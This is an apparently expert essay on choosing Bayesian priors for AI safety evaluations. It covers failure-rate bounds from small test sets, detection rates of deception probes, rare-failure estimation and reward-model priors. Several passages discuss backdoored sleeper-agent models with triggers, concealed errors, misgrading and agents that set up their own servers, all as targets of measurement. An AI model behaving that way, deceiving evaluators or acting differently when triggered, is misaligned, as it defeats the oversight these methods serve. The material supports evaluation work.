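Hong and colleagues put a uniform Beta(1, 1) prior on the probability that one response beats another. Their reward model takes a few example comparisons as input, along with the pair to be judged. It gives each response a utility score and a confidence score, and these scores define a Beta distribution for the preference probability. The distribution's mean is the usual Bradley-Terry probability, and the confidence scores determine its width.

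Training balances the fit to the recorded preference against the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the uniform prior, with weight λ on the divergence. If the network could set its outputs freely for each pair, the best distribution would be Beta(1 + 1/λ, 1). A recorded preference thus counts as 1/λ wins, and the fitted probability is (1 + 1/λ)/(2 + 1/λ). With λ = 1, this is two-thirds, the ordinary Bayesian estimate after one win. Hong and colleagues chose λ = 0.1, so each preference counts as ten wins, which limits the probability to 92%. In their main version, they also divide λ by the number of examples. With 16 examples, each preference counts as 160 wins, and the limit rises to 99.4%, or a score difference of 5.1.

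Hong and colleagues' reward model uses few comparisons only at test time. They first trained it on a public preference data set, then gave it between one and 64 examples at test time. On RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, its accuracy was 60.5% with one example, 67.6% with eight and 70.8% with 64. A conventional Bradley-Terry reward model scored 70.2% without any examples, so the new model was less accurate when it had few. Its advantage is that it could also follow examples whose labels Hong and colleagues had reversed.

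A separate test isolates the effect of the prior. Hong and colleagues reversed the labels on a varying share of the examples and measured the gap between that share and the share of decisions that followed the reversed preference. With 32 examples, the average gap was 0.26 for a Bradley-Terry version trained with examples and 0.25 for their own model without the prior term. Adding the prior reduced the gap to 0.14 with a fixed λ and 0.10 with a declining one. With four examples, the fixed λ did better, with a gap of 0.20 against 0.24. The prior clearly made a difference, but the measure is odd because a model scores well by splitting its decisions in proportion to the examples, which is different from giving probabilities of 80% to events that happen 80% of the time.

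Hong and colleagues also used the model as the reward for training a small language model on mathematics. Accuracy on the MATH500 test was 53.8%, compared with 51.4% for a Bradley-Terry reward model built on a different language model. Strengthening the prior to λ = 0.5 lowered accuracy to 50.2%. The limit on fitted probabilities applies to the training pairs and doesn't limit the scores of the unfamiliar responses that a system finds when it optimises the reward.

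### Priors on a reward model's weights

For a linear reward model, the evaluator can set the scale of a normal prior on the weights by nearly the same rule as for probes. The scale is 2.5 divided by the typical length of h_A − h_B, the difference between the two responses' activations, instead of the typical length of a single transcript's activations. The evaluator should measure that length on pairs that share a prompt, because two responses to the same prompt may have similar activations and therefore a shorter difference.

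Developers often draw the final layer's initial weights from a normal distribution with variance 1/(D + 1), where D is the number of activations. If a typical activation is about 1 in size, the initial scores have a standard deviation of about 1. This would be a fairly narrow prior, but ordinary training uses the distribution only as a starting point and doesn't pull the weights back towards it.

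A prior's implications are harder to see when the evaluator trains the whole network. Zhou and Biyik (2026) reduce the problem to 200 dimensions in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*. They train a small reward network on eight comparisons, record its weights during training, and find the 200 directions in which the weights varied most. They then put a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 0.07 on movement along each direction and update that distribution after every new comparison.

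Zero in this prior represents the network obtained from the first eight comparisons, so the prior is centred on a rough initial guess about the reward. It also rules out any network outside the 200 directions. The variance of 0.07 doesn't by itself give a plausible range, because its effect on preferences depends on how sensitive the network's scores are to each direction. To see that effect, an evaluator would have to draw networks from the prior and look at the preferences they predict.

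Zhou and Biyik tested the method on 12 simulated robot-control tasks, with 60 comparisons after the initial eight. They generated the labels from known rewards and made roughly 5% to 15% of them wrong. They scored each method by the probability it gave to held-out preferences throughout learning. Their method beat an ensemble of networks, dropout and a Laplace approximation, all common ways to estimate a network's uncertainty. It roughly tied with a method that samples the last layer's weights, but it took 12 minutes instead of 780.

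The results were sensitive to the prior's variance and to the assumed noise in the labels. With a wide prior and little assumed noise, performance improved for a few comparisons and then steadily declined. With a narrow prior and high assumed noise, the network barely learned. Zhou and Biyik tried a range of values to find good ones, which would be difficult for someone with only 68 comparisons in total. None of the methods did well at predicting labels from crowdworkers with differing preferences, and a single normal posterior can't represent two groups with different preferences.

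When a reward is linear in named features, different weights can have different priors. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses this for a simulated robot arm that has seen ten demonstrations by a simulated person. The demonstrations may teach the robot to keep a coffee cup upright but not how far to stay from a person. For features that the demonstrations covered well, the prior keeps the estimated weights and their uncertainty. The prior is flat for features that they covered poorly, and tight around zero for features that a language model labels as irrelevant, such as the distance to an apple. The flat prior causes no trouble because the weight vector can't be longer than 1.

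The robot then asks a person to compare pairs of movements, choosing the pairs that should be most informative about the uncertain weights. In simulation, Merker and colleagues compared this prior with the standard approach, which keeps everything the demonstrations implied. Averaged over 20 settings, the new prior recovered 13.0% more reward after five comparisons and 11.3% more after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four comparisons in one setting. A version that only tightened the prior on the irrelevant weights gained less, so much of the benefit came from discarding misleading information from the demonstrations.

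The prior also helped in a study with 12 people, who each answered ten comparisons per task. In that study, however, Merker and colleagues told the system which feature the demonstrations had covered poorly. In the simulations, the system had to infer that feature, and it sometimes flattened the prior on one that the demonstrations had covered well. Performance then started lower and stayed lower until new comparisons replaced the lost information.

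An evaluator could use the same approach for AI responses, with a tight prior on the weight for length and a wide one on the weight for concealing an error. The tight prior would need stronger justification, because if people do prefer longer answers, a handful of comparisons won't outweigh the prior.

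## Estimating failure and detection rates from small test sets

A failure rate and a detection rate (the share of real cases that a probe catches) are each a single number, so a prior on either is much easier to inspect than a prior on thousands of probe coefficients. The evaluator estimates both by counting how often something happened in a fixed number of trials, and a beta prior makes the calculation simple enough to check by hand.

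### Imaginary passes and failures

The usual prior for a rate p is a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to p^(a−1) (1−p)^(b−1). If the evaluator then sees k failures in n independent trials, the posterior is Beta(a + k, b + n − k). This is the Beta-binomial model. Its parameters are pseudo-observations: a is a number of imaginary failures and b a number of imaginary passes. The posterior mean is

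(a + k) / (a + b + n).

The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), adds one imaginary failure and one imaginary success to the data, and the Jeffreys prior adds half of each. For six dishonest transcripts in 200, the uniform prior gives a mean of 3.5% and a 95% credible interval from 1.4% to 6.4%. A 95% credible interval contains the rate with 95% probability, given the prior and the data. A 95% confidence interval comes from a method whose intervals contain the true rate in 95% of repeated samples, whatever that rate is. With small test sets, a method can have one of these properties without the other.

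### No failures in 50 trials

Suppose an agent passes all 50 trials of a test. The exact frequentist 95% upper bound on its failure rate is the rate p at which 50 straight passes would have a 5% chance. Solving (1−p)^50 = 0.05 gives 5.8%. A uniform prior changes the exponent to 51 and the bound to 5.7%, as if the agent had passed one more trial. Someone who expects about one failure in a hundred trials might choose a Beta(1, 99) prior, which changes the exponent to 149 and the bound to 2.0%.

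| Method | Imaginary failures and passes | 95% upper bound before any trials | After 0 failures in 50 | After 0 failures in 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact frequentist | none | 100% | 5.8% | 0.60% |
| Uniform prior | 1 and 1 | 95% | 5.7% | 0.60% |
| Normal prior on the log-odds, standard deviation 2.5 | no exact equivalent | 98% | 4.6% | 0.59% |
| Jeffreys prior | ½ and ½ | 99% | 3.8% | 0.38% |
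| Beta(1, 99) | 1 and 99 | 3.0% | 2.0% | 0.50% |

Under a Beta(1, 99) prior, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate was already 3.0% before any trials, and 50 clean trials lowered it only to 2.0%. The prior counts as 99 imaginary passes, about twice the number of real ones. A reader who sees only "below 2.0% with 95% probability" can't tell that most of the evidence comes from the prior.

After 500 clean trials, Beta(1, 99) gives a higher upper bound on the failure rate than the Jeffreys prior. With this much data, the bound depends far more on the prior's imaginary failures (a) than on its imaginary passes (b). The one imaginary failure in Beta(1, 99) gives a bound of about 3.0/n, while the half failure in the Jeffreys prior gives about 1.9/n. An evaluator who wants a cautious upper bound should therefore check a as well as b.

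The bounds also differ in coverage. If the true rate is 4%, 13% of 50-trial tests will have no failures, and the Jeffreys bound will then be too low. The Beta(1, 99) bound is also too low after one failure, so it is too low 40% of the time. The exact and uniform bounds are never too low at this rate. A Bayesian would expect this, since a rate of 4% is unlikely under Beta(1, 99), but the developer and the regulator may not both accept that assumption.

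### A probe that catches eight of ten

Evaluators usually estimate detection rates from even smaller samples, because they need confirmed positives. If a probe detects eight of ten positives, a uniform prior gives a posterior of Beta(9, 3), with a mean of 75% and a 95% interval from 48% to 94%. The textbook calculation, 80% plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, gives an interval from 55% to 105%.

The width of this range matters when the evaluator uses the probe to estimate how much misbehaviour there is. Suppose the probe flags 20 transcripts in deployment and a human confirms all of them. If the detection rate is 94%, there were probably about 21 cases in total, but if it is 48%, there were probably about 41 and the probe missed about half of them. Collecting more transcripts from deployment won't narrow this range much, because the uncertainty comes from having only ten test cases.

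The ten positives must also resemble those in deployment. If the evaluator found them with the same probe or a similar one, the estimated detection rate will be too high, and the interval won't account for this bias.

### How often the intervals are right

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested several intervals by simulation. They drew 100 true accuracy rates from a uniform distribution and, for each rate, simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). They repeated this 80,000-test experiment with five random seeds.

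The textbook interval relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which says that averages of many independent results are roughly normal. Its coverage was too low at every test size. Even with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. For smaller tests, direct calculation gives coverage of 77% with ten questions and 50% with three. With three questions and uniformly distributed true rates, half of all tests end in a perfect score or a score of zero. The estimated standard error is then zero, so the interval has no width and misses the true rate. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed results, also had poor coverage.

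The Beta-binomial model with a uniform prior and the Wilson interval, a frequentist method from 1927, both did well at all sizes. The Wilson interval includes every rate p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, where the standard error is computed from p instead of from the observed rate. Its width therefore stays sensible when the observed rate is 0% or 100%. For eight successes out of ten, it runs from 49% to 94%, almost the same as the Bayesian interval. The exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval never has less than its stated coverage, but Bowyer and colleagues advise against it because it is wider than necessary.

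The Bayesian method was guaranteed to do well in the main experiment, because the true rates were drawn from the same uniform distribution that the method used as its prior. When the two match, 95% credible intervals contain the true rate 95% of the time on average, whatever the sample size. The experiment therefore shows that the textbook interval is poor, but it can't show whether a uniform prior is a good choice.

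In an appendix, Bowyer and colleagues kept the uniform prior for the analysis but drew the true rates from three other distributions, with means of 50%, 83% and 17%, or fixed them at 50%, 80% and 95%. The mismatch made credible intervals too wide in small tests, but the problem faded fairly quickly as the tests grew. The Bayesian intervals generally contained the true rate at least as often as the textbook intervals did.

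### Coverage when failures are rare

None of those true rates is close to zero, where most safety evaluators hope their failure rates will be. A fixed accuracy of 95% means a 5% failure rate, but the failures that worry safety teams may be hundreds of times rarer.

When the true failure rate is very low, the usual two-sided credible interval can miss it every time. The code that Bowyer and colleagues recommend returns an equal-tailed interval, which leaves out 2.5% of the posterior at each end. With a uniform prior and no failures in 50 trials, this interval runs from 0.05% to 7.0%. With one or more failures it would start even higher, so if the true rate is one in 10,000 (0.01%), its coverage is zero. The uniform prior gives only 0.05% of its probability to rates below 0.05%.

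The remedy is to report either a one-sided upper bound or the highest-density interval, the shortest interval containing 95% of the posterior. When no failures are observed, both range from zero to 5.7%. The Wilson interval also starts at zero in this case.

Coverage errors are milder at moderately low rates. With 50 trials and a true rate of 1%, the Wilson interval and the equal-tailed credible interval both have 91% coverage, because they miss the true rate whenever there are two or more failures. The exact interval has 99% coverage. An evaluator who needs guaranteed coverage for a rare failure may reasonably accept its extra width.

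### Trials that resemble one another

All these calculations treat the trials as independent. But test sets often contain several versions of one scenario, or several runs of one prompt, and an agent that passes the first will probably pass the rest.

Bowyer and colleagues account for clusters of related questions by adding a second layer to the model. The model has an overall rate θ, and each cluster has its own rate, drawn from Beta(dθ, d(1−θ)). The larger d is, the more similar the clusters' rates are. In simulations with clustered questions, only the Bayesian method that modelled the clusters produced intervals with the right coverage at every sample size. Intervals based on standard errors adjusted for clustering still had the wrong coverage in small tests.

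With d = 1, the mean of their prior, two runs from the same cluster have a correlation of 0.5. Fifty trials, ten on each of five scenarios, then give only about as much information as nine independent trials, so an upper bound of 5.8% would be far too optimistic.

### Learning the prior from related tasks

A hierarchical model uses data from related tasks to set how strongly it shrinks each estimate. It models each task's log-odds of failure as a draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and estimates μ and σ from all the tasks together.

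Suppose an evaluator runs 20 trials on each of ten tasks and sees ten failures in total. If each task has exactly one failure, the estimated spread between tasks, σ, is small and every task's estimated failure rate is close to 5%. If all ten failures come from one task, σ is large and each estimate stays near that task's observed rate. This method, called partial pooling, acts like a prior whose strength depends on how much the tasks vary.

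Trials with no failures contain almost no information about σ. If none of the 200 trials fails, treating them as one large test gives an upper bound of 1.5% under a uniform prior, while treating each task separately gives 13%. A hierarchical model gives a bound between these two, and its value depends largely on the prior on σ. Empirical Bayes has the same weakness when one response wins all five of its comparisons.

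*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025) presents a hierarchical framework for AI evaluations, developed at the UK AI Security Institute, and emphasises tests with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. According to the institute's announcement, solving a single agentic task can cost hundreds of dollars in tokens, so evaluators often can't afford larger tests.

In the first example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. Its estimated accuracy was 47% on coding (interval 44% to 49%) and 84% on reasoning (83% to 85%). A second example compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on four benchmarks and reaches much the same conclusions as ordinary t-tests, but shows the size of the differences more clearly.

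The priors in these examples would be risky for small safety tests. The prior on σ is half-normal (the positive half of a normal distribution) with a scale of 0.1, so σ has a 95% chance of being below 0.2. If the typical failure rate is 3% and σ is 0.2, 95% of tasks have failure rates between 2.0% and 4.4%. The log-odds of Claude's accuracy on coding and reasoning differed by 1.8, so the prior was badly wrong about those two domains. It did little harm because thousands of answers outweighed it. With only ten questions per domain, it would have pulled both estimates nearly all the way to their common average.

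The prior on μ is centred on 50% with a standard deviation of about 1.1, which is close to the narrow normal prior that gave an estimate of 10.6% from 20 transcripts with no failures. An evaluator using this framework to study rare failures should centre the prior on μ at a plausible failure rate and widen both priors.

The third example uses GAIA, a benchmark of 165 agentic tasks, with about ten attempts per task for each of several models and reasoning settings. On most tasks, the models passed either every attempt or none. Luettgau and colleagues therefore compared an ordinary binomial model with one that draws a separate success rate for each task from a Beta distribution. The second statistical model scored better on an information criterion that approximates predictive accuracy on new data, and they recommend it for agentic evaluations.

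Luettgau and colleagues provide less evidence on small samples than their emphasis suggests. The GAIA data had few attempts per task but 11,650 observations in total. They didn't compare estimates from small subsets with those from the full data, or simulate tests with known rates to measure coverage. Partial pooling has a good record in other fields, so it probably helps here too, but they didn't measure how much.

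### Running the same prompt many times

A model's answer to a fixed prompt varies because software picks each token at random from the model's predicted distribution. Evaluators often use greedy decoding instead, which always takes the most probable token. They then get one answer per prompt and learn nothing about the other answers the model could give.

In *Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Longjohn, Wu and colleagues (2025) estimated a separate refusal probability for each prompt. They sent GPT-4o mini 100 requests that it should refuse, sampled up to 50 answers to each and gave each refusal probability a Jeffreys prior. Under greedy decoding, the model refused 98 of the 100 requests. With 50 sampled answers per prompt, the most probable number of prompts with a refusal probability above 95% was 94. At least one prompt had a very low refusal probability.

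The prior affects the figure of 94 more than one might expect, given that it adds only one imaginary answer per prompt. If a model refuses ten times out of ten on every prompt, each prompt has a 70% chance under the Jeffreys prior of having a refusal probability above 95%, so the expected count over 100 prompts is 70. A uniform prior gives 43. With 50 refusals out of 50, the expected counts are 98 under the Jeffreys prior and 93 under the uniform prior. The 100 weak priors together have a strong effect on the total, as thousands of weak priors do in a probe. Part of the gap between 94 and 100 therefore comes from the prior and the limited sample.

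A hierarchical prior would reduce this effect by pooling information across prompts about how often the model refuses. Longjohn and colleagues kept the prompts independent and instead used the posterior to choose which prompt to run next, favouring those whose next answer would most reduce the uncertainty in the total. In a comparison of two models' answers to 80 prompts, this method reduced the uncertainty faster than cycling through the prompts in order. It made no clear difference for refusals, where most prompts behaved alike.

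Their intervals apply only to these 100 prompts. Running each one 1,000 times would show how the model responds to those prompts, but not to other prompts.

### Why a prior can't replace trials

If an evaluator runs 2,000 trials, the probability of seeing no failures is 98.0% when the true failure rate is one in 100,000 and 99.98% when it is one in ten million. These likelihoods differ by a factor of only 1.02, so a record with no failures barely distinguishes between two rates that differ by a factor of 100. Between these rates, the posterior has almost the same shape as the prior.

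An evaluator needs about 300,000 trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below one in 100,000. After only 2,000 such trials, a prior with one imaginary failure would need about 298,000 imaginary passes to give the same bound, or nearly 150 for each real one, so the bound would come almost entirely from the prior. Estimating the rate takes even more trials than bounding it. The relative standard error is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of failures, so a 10% error requires 100 failures, or about ten million trials at a rate of one in 100,000.

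*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites a 2025 test in which a version of OpenAI's o4-mini never misgraded anything in 2,800 runs. The exact 95% upper bound on the misgrading rate is 0.11%. A rate of 0.1% would mean 10,000 failures over ten million coding sessions.

### Making rare failures common enough to count

Instead of adding imaginary data, Reichherzer and colleagues change the model until the failure is common, count it there and work back to the original rate. Their method, ALE, needs two versions of a model, one from before and one from after safety training. For each next token it computes

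log p_α = log p_before + α (log p_before − log p_after) + constant.

Setting α to −1 gives the safer model, and setting it to 0 gives the earlier one. Values above 0 extrapolate beyond the earlier model in the unsafe direction, which makes the failure more frequent.

The next step is to choose an α large enough that failures are no longer rare, but small enough that the trend has not flattened, which happens when nearly every output is a failure. ALE finds a value just before the trend bends by measuring, without labels, how far the outputs at each α have moved from the earlier model's. It then draws 1,024 outputs at that value and labels them all. In the main example, where the model should compare secret tokens safely, the chosen α was 4.5 and 124 of the 1,024 outputs failed.

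Those failures also provide the slope of the trend. The log of the failure rate changes with α as fast as the log-probabilities of the sampled failures do on average, and the software can compute that average rate from the token probabilities. ALE extends a straight line with that slope back to the original model.

Reichherzer and colleagues compared 41 such estimates with direct counts, some of which took hundreds of thousands of outputs. ALE came within a factor of three in 37 cases, at rates as low as a few in 100,000. Of the other four estimates, one was an eighth of the direct count and another was five times too high.

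The alternative is importance sampling, which reweights each failure by how likely it is under the original model relative to the amplified model. It doesn't rely on a straight-line fit, and it was slightly more accurate on short expressions that can fail in only one way. But it can't account for failures that the amplified model never produces. On one programming task, the original model's failures took forms that the amplified sample lacked. The resulting estimate was about 1% of the direct count, and an evaluator without that count would have had no sign of the error.

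ALE replaces a prior on the rate with an assumption about how the rate changes along one path. This is an improvement because the evaluator can check part of the path with real outputs, though not the part that matters most. The tests cover only Qwen3-8B and short pieces of code. ALE also requires token probabilities from both versions, which outside evaluators of closed models seldom have.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studies even rarer events in small transformers, with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones, such as six one-in-ten steps for a one-in-a-million event. At each step, it keeps the activations closest to triggering the event and generates new ones near them. To keep the new activations realistic, it fits a distribution to ordinary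 activations and uses it as a prior, so the estimate will be wrong if that distribution is wrong.

They also argue that the best estimator depends on how bad each kind of error is. Their method usually did better when underestimates and overestimates were equally bad, but an older method that tends to overestimate could do better when underestimates were much worse. Methods that search for triggering inputs often found none and returned an estimate of zero, which some standard scoring rules can't handle.

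### What a clean record covers

Some dangerous tasks, such as an agent setting up its own servers, have many steps. A 2024 evaluation at Google DeepMind divided such tasks into milestones, started the agent at each milestone ten times and counted how often it reached the next one. On one task with four milestones, two Gemini 1.0 models failed all 40 attempts. The evaluators put a uniform prior on each milestone's success rate and concluded, with 97.5% probability, that a complete run would succeed less than once in 2,700 tries.

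The four uniform priors contributed to that result. Before any testing, they imply a median chance of 2.5% that the agent completes all four milestones. With ten milestones and ten uniform priors, the median falls to about one in 16,000. An evaluator can therefore make an agent look safer by dividing the task into more milestones. Placing a prior on the chance of completing the whole task would avoid this.

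*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, by Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), reanalyses the clean record without a prior. It calculates, with 97.5% confidence, how many attempts an agent could make in deployment before its chance of finishing the task exceeds 1%. If each failure sends the agent back to the start, the limit is 169 attempts by a simple formula and 185 by a computer-assisted proof. If the agent keeps its progress, the limit is only ten.

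The smaller number comes from assuming that all four milestones have the same success rate. The highest rate compatible with 40 failed attempts is then 8.8%, because (1 − 0.088)^40 is about 1/40. An agent that keeps its progress needs any four successes. At 8.8% per attempt, it has a 0.8% chance of getting them in ten attempts and a 1.2% chance in eleven. An agent that loses its progress needs four successes in a row, which is much less likely.

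Both calculations assume that success rates in deployment are never higher than in the test, whatever has happened so far. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out that the test doesn't check this. The assumption fails if the agent learns from its mistakes or finds a route that skips a milestone. It also fails if attempts succeed or fail together for some hidden reason, such as a weakness in one company's network. More clean trials of the same kind would tighten the bound without making any of these problems less likely.

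## Justifying the plausible range when people disagree about it

A Beta(1, 99) prior on the failure rate adds 99 imaginary passes to a safety test, and anyone who doubts the result may reasonably ask where they came from. Sometimes the choice of prior hardly matters. Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt (2017) contrast 40 successes in 75 trials with 75 successes in 75 in *The prior can generally only be understood in the context of the likelihood*. If an agent passes 40 of 75 trials, the uniform and Jeffreys priors both give an estimated pass rate of 53%. If it passes all 75, the uniform prior gives an estimated failure rate of 1.3% and the Jeffreys prior 0.7%. Safety evaluators are usually in the second situation, where two reasonable priors can give estimates that differ by a factor of two.

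### Convention, and Rainey's objection

The limit of 5 on the log-odds scale is a convention. It is attractive in a dispute mainly because nobody chose it to suit the case at hand. But it was not derived from AI systems, and Gelman and colleagues offered it only as a placeholder for users to supplement with real information when they have it.

The political scientist Carlisle Rainey went further in *Dealing with Separation in Logistic Regression Models* (2016), arguing that under separation the prior determines how large the estimate is, so analysts who accept a software default make the most important choice in the analysis without giving a reason for it. Rainey found that the Jeffreys prior, which is popular because it is automatic, often produces smaller estimates and narrower intervals than even highly sceptical priors. The earlier example of twelve transcripts and an edited test file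 was an exception.

Rainey's remedy is to check the part of the prior that still matters once the data have settled the coefficient's sign. The analyst draws coefficients from the prior, discards those with the wrong sign, converts the rest into probabilities and judges whether they are believable. For the edited test file, in a sample where half the transcripts are dishonest, a Cauchy prior with a scale of 2.5 leaves a 17% probability that the feature makes dishonesty more than 99% likely, compared with 0.02% for a normal prior with the same scale. An evaluator who knows that agents often edit test files for innocent reasons has good grounds to prefer the normal prior, and no default prior includes that knowledge.

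### Ranges from earlier fits

The best source of a range is a large body of earlier results, when one exists. Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt discuss a published claim that beautiful parents have more daughters. In a survey of about 3,000 people, the most attractive parents had 8 percentage points more girls than the others, with a standard error of 3.3. A uniform prior gives a 99.2% probability that the difference is real. But demographers know from millions of births that the share of girls is about 48.5% and differs by half a percentage point or less between most groups. A normal prior with a standard deviation of half a point reduces the estimate from 8 points to 0.2.

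Few people would dispute that range, because it rests on far more data than the study itself. AI evaluators have no similar body of data, and published probes would be a biased sample because researchers are more likely to publish probes that work. Selection also affected the sex-ratio study, where a regression on the full five-point attractiveness scale gave a difference of only 3.0 points, with a standard error of 2.7, but the paper featured the comparison that gave 8. A range based on such headline results would be too wide, so evaluators could record every coefficient and failure rate they estimate, including the unremarkable ones.

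### Asking experts

Experts know things that no dataset contains, such as why a particular agent tends to edit test files, but they are often overconfident and they disagree with each other. In Sarma and Kay's survey of researchers, people who all wanted a weakly informative prior chose scales that differed by a factor of five. Formal procedures, such as the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, record in writing how the experts reached their judgements, which at least lets critics make specific objections.

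Few experts have seen many cases of serious AI misbehaviour because it is so rare, and many of those few work for the developers. An evaluator will usually get better answers by asking them about outcomes, such as how many of the next 100 transcripts would contain a concealed error, than by asking about coefficients.

### Asking language models

An analyst can consult a language model instead of experts, at lower cost. The analyst describes each input variable and asks the model for a plausible coefficient and its uncertainty. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (Zou and Liu, 2026) tested this practice on small regressions with 4 to 10 inputs, mostly using 20 to 50 training examples.

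Each model was told to act as an expert statistician and, without seeing the data, to give a mean, a standard deviation and a one-sentence reason for each coefficient. Claude Opus 4.7 answered three times on each of five benchmarks. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model, answered for those and for everything else. The benchmarks covered Californian house prices (one real version and one with invented coefficients), diabetes, breast cancer, a stress test with random coefficients, and 1,434 house sales in New York City from May and June 2026. The New York sales took place after both models' training data ended, so neither could have memorised them.

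For most benchmarks, Zou and Liu drew 100 random training samples of each size and compared the elicited priors with the best prior centred on zero. The zero-centred priors included some whose width was fitted to the data, so this was a harder test than beating maximum likelihood. On the New York sales, the elicited prior reduced prediction error by 5.8% with 20 examples and 2.2% with 50, but the gain vanished by 100. The gains were smaller on the diabetes data and the partly invented housing data. On the real Californian data, Claude's prior did worse, with an average error of 2.16 against 1.73 for the best zero-centred prior, mainly because of a few extreme test points.

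Zou and Liu then used a fixed rule to select 18 further problems from public collections, with priors from the smaller model. At 20 examples, the elicited prior helped on six problems, reducing the error by 1.7% to 7.4%. It made little difference on eight and hurt on four, increasing the error by 8.8% to 57%. Two of those four were synthetic datasets whose descriptions had nothing to do with how their creators generated the numbers. The largest increase in error was much bigger than the largest reduction, and an evaluator with 20 labels can't easily tell whether the prior is helping or hurting.

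Asking again doesn't solve the problem. The errors in the elicited coefficients had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated answers, paraphrases of the prompt and the two companies' models. If the errors have a correlation of 0.95, the average of 20 answers is about as accurate as 1.05 independent answers. Zou and Liu found that averaging 20 real answers was no better than using one. Treating the answers as independent evidence reduced the coverage of the 90% intervals on the diabetes data from 76% with one answer to 10% with 20.

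These shared errors arise partly because the models give each input's association with the outcome on its own, whereas a regression coefficient holds the other inputs fixed. In California, for example, the numbers of rooms and bedrooms are correlated, so their separate associations with price differ from their coefficients. Explicitly asking the models for effects with the other inputs held fixed barely helped.

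Zou and Liu also tested where the information in the priors came from. When they removed the inputs' names, Claude returned a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 every time. When they gave the New York columns neutral names and attached the descriptions to the wrong columns, the priors followed the descriptions in all 20 trials. The models were good at predicting signs and recognising irrelevant inputs but poor at estimating magnitudes. Their 95% intervals contained from 10% to 100% of the true coefficients, depending on the benchmark.

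This rules out the method for probes on raw activations, which have no names or descriptions. It might work for named features of a transcript, such as its length or whether the agent edited a test file. For these, Zou and Liu's results support using the model's answer for the centre of the prior but not for its width. Letting the data set the width cut the harm on the stress test to about a quarter. A mixture of the elicited prior and a zero-centred one did better still, and on the 18 outside problems its error stayed within 7.5% of the best method's. But most of the audit used one small model, and all of it concerned tables of named variables.

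### When a tighter range predicts better

The same audit contains a warning about settling disputes by predictive accuracy. Zou and Liu also varied the width of a prior centred on zero, using 20 examples from the real Californian data. They treated the coefficients from a fit to the full dataset as the true ones.

| Prior on each coefficient | Average prediction error | Same, without extreme test points | Error in the coefficients | Coverage of 90% intervals |
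|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, variance 4 | 2.223 | 0.708 | 0.883 | 0.89 |
| Normal, variance 1 | 2.193 | 0.705 | 0.753 | 0.90 |
| Normal, variance 0.25 | 2.150 | 0.713 | 0.845 | 0.79 |
| Normal, variance 0.1 | 2.039 | 0.732 | 0.983 | 0.59 |
| Claude's elicited prior | 2.160 | 0.686 | 0.793 | 0.64 |

Tightening the variance from 1 to 0.1 lowers the average prediction error by 7%, but it also cuts the coverage of the coefficient intervals from 0.90 to 0.59. The improvement comes from a few extreme houses, and without them the tighter prior predicts slightly worse. Increasing the number of examples to 50 doesn't improve the tighter prior's coverage, which is still only 0.58.

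Two analysts could therefore use this table to defend different ranges. An analyst who wants a detector that avoids huge errors might choose a variance of 0.1, while one who will report which features predict dishonesty, and how strongly, should choose 1. They need to agree on the estimate's purpose before they argue about the prior.

### Effects that the default treats as implausible

Critics of the limit of 5 can object that AI systems are unlike voters and patients. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained language models that behaved normally until a trigger appeared in the prompt. If a trigger raises the rate of bad behaviour from 0.1% to 99%, the log-odds rise by 11.5. Under a normal prior with a scale of 2.5, an effect at least this large in either direction has a probability of about four in a million.

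Suppose an agent misbehaves in all 20 trials with a suspected trigger and in none of 20 trials without it. With the trigger coded as ±0.5 and no intercept, this normal prior gives a coefficient estimate of 6.0, which corresponds to misbehaviour rates of 95% with the trigger and 5% without it. A Cauchy prior with the same scale gives 9.2, or rates of 99% and 1%. The normal prior therefore makes the agent look less dangerous with the trigger, and more dangerous without it, than the Cauchy prior does.

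Probes can also be stronger than the default allows. Natarajan and colleagues trained probes on 80% of each of ten deception datasets and tested them on the rest. On nine of the ten, the AUC was at least 0.993. To compare that figure with the limit of 5, suppose the probe's scores are normally distributed with equal spread among honest and dishonest answers, and that the two groups are equally large. If the group averages are D standard deviations apart, then

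AUC = Φ(D/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and a change of two overall standard deviations in the score moves the log-odds by D√(4 + D²).

| AUC | Change in the log-odds | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 1.5 | Average of Natarajan and colleagues' baseline probe over ten datasets |
| 0.80 | 2.7 | Average when they choose the best type of probe for each dataset in hindsight |
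| 0.90 | 5 | The limit in the 2008 default |
| 0.98 | 10 | A change that Gelman and colleagues say they rarely encounter |
| 0.993 | 14 | Probes trained and tested on the same dataset |

On this evidence, the critics are right about probes used on only one kind of data. The best reply is that the probes in the first two rows, which were trained on simple facts and tested on realistic deception, were much weaker, and the range of 2.5 comfortably includes them. A deployed probe will be used on transcripts that differ from its training set, and near-perfect separation within one dataset may reflect that dataset's style or topic. A prior that allows for a change of 14 would let the probe's predictions be just as confident on transcripts where its AUC is 0.69.

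An evaluator who suspects a trigger has specific information about one input and can give it a wide prior while keeping the default for the others. This follows from Rainey's argument. A Cauchy prior with a scale of 2.5, for example, puts 14% of its probability on effects of magnitude 11.5 or more.

### Conservative estimates and cautious decisions

Statisticians who call a prior conservative usually mean that it contains less information than the analyst has. Safety evaluators may take the word to mean that the estimate leans towards overestimating risk. A prior can be conservative in the first sense but not the second, because shrinkage can either raise or lower the estimated risk.

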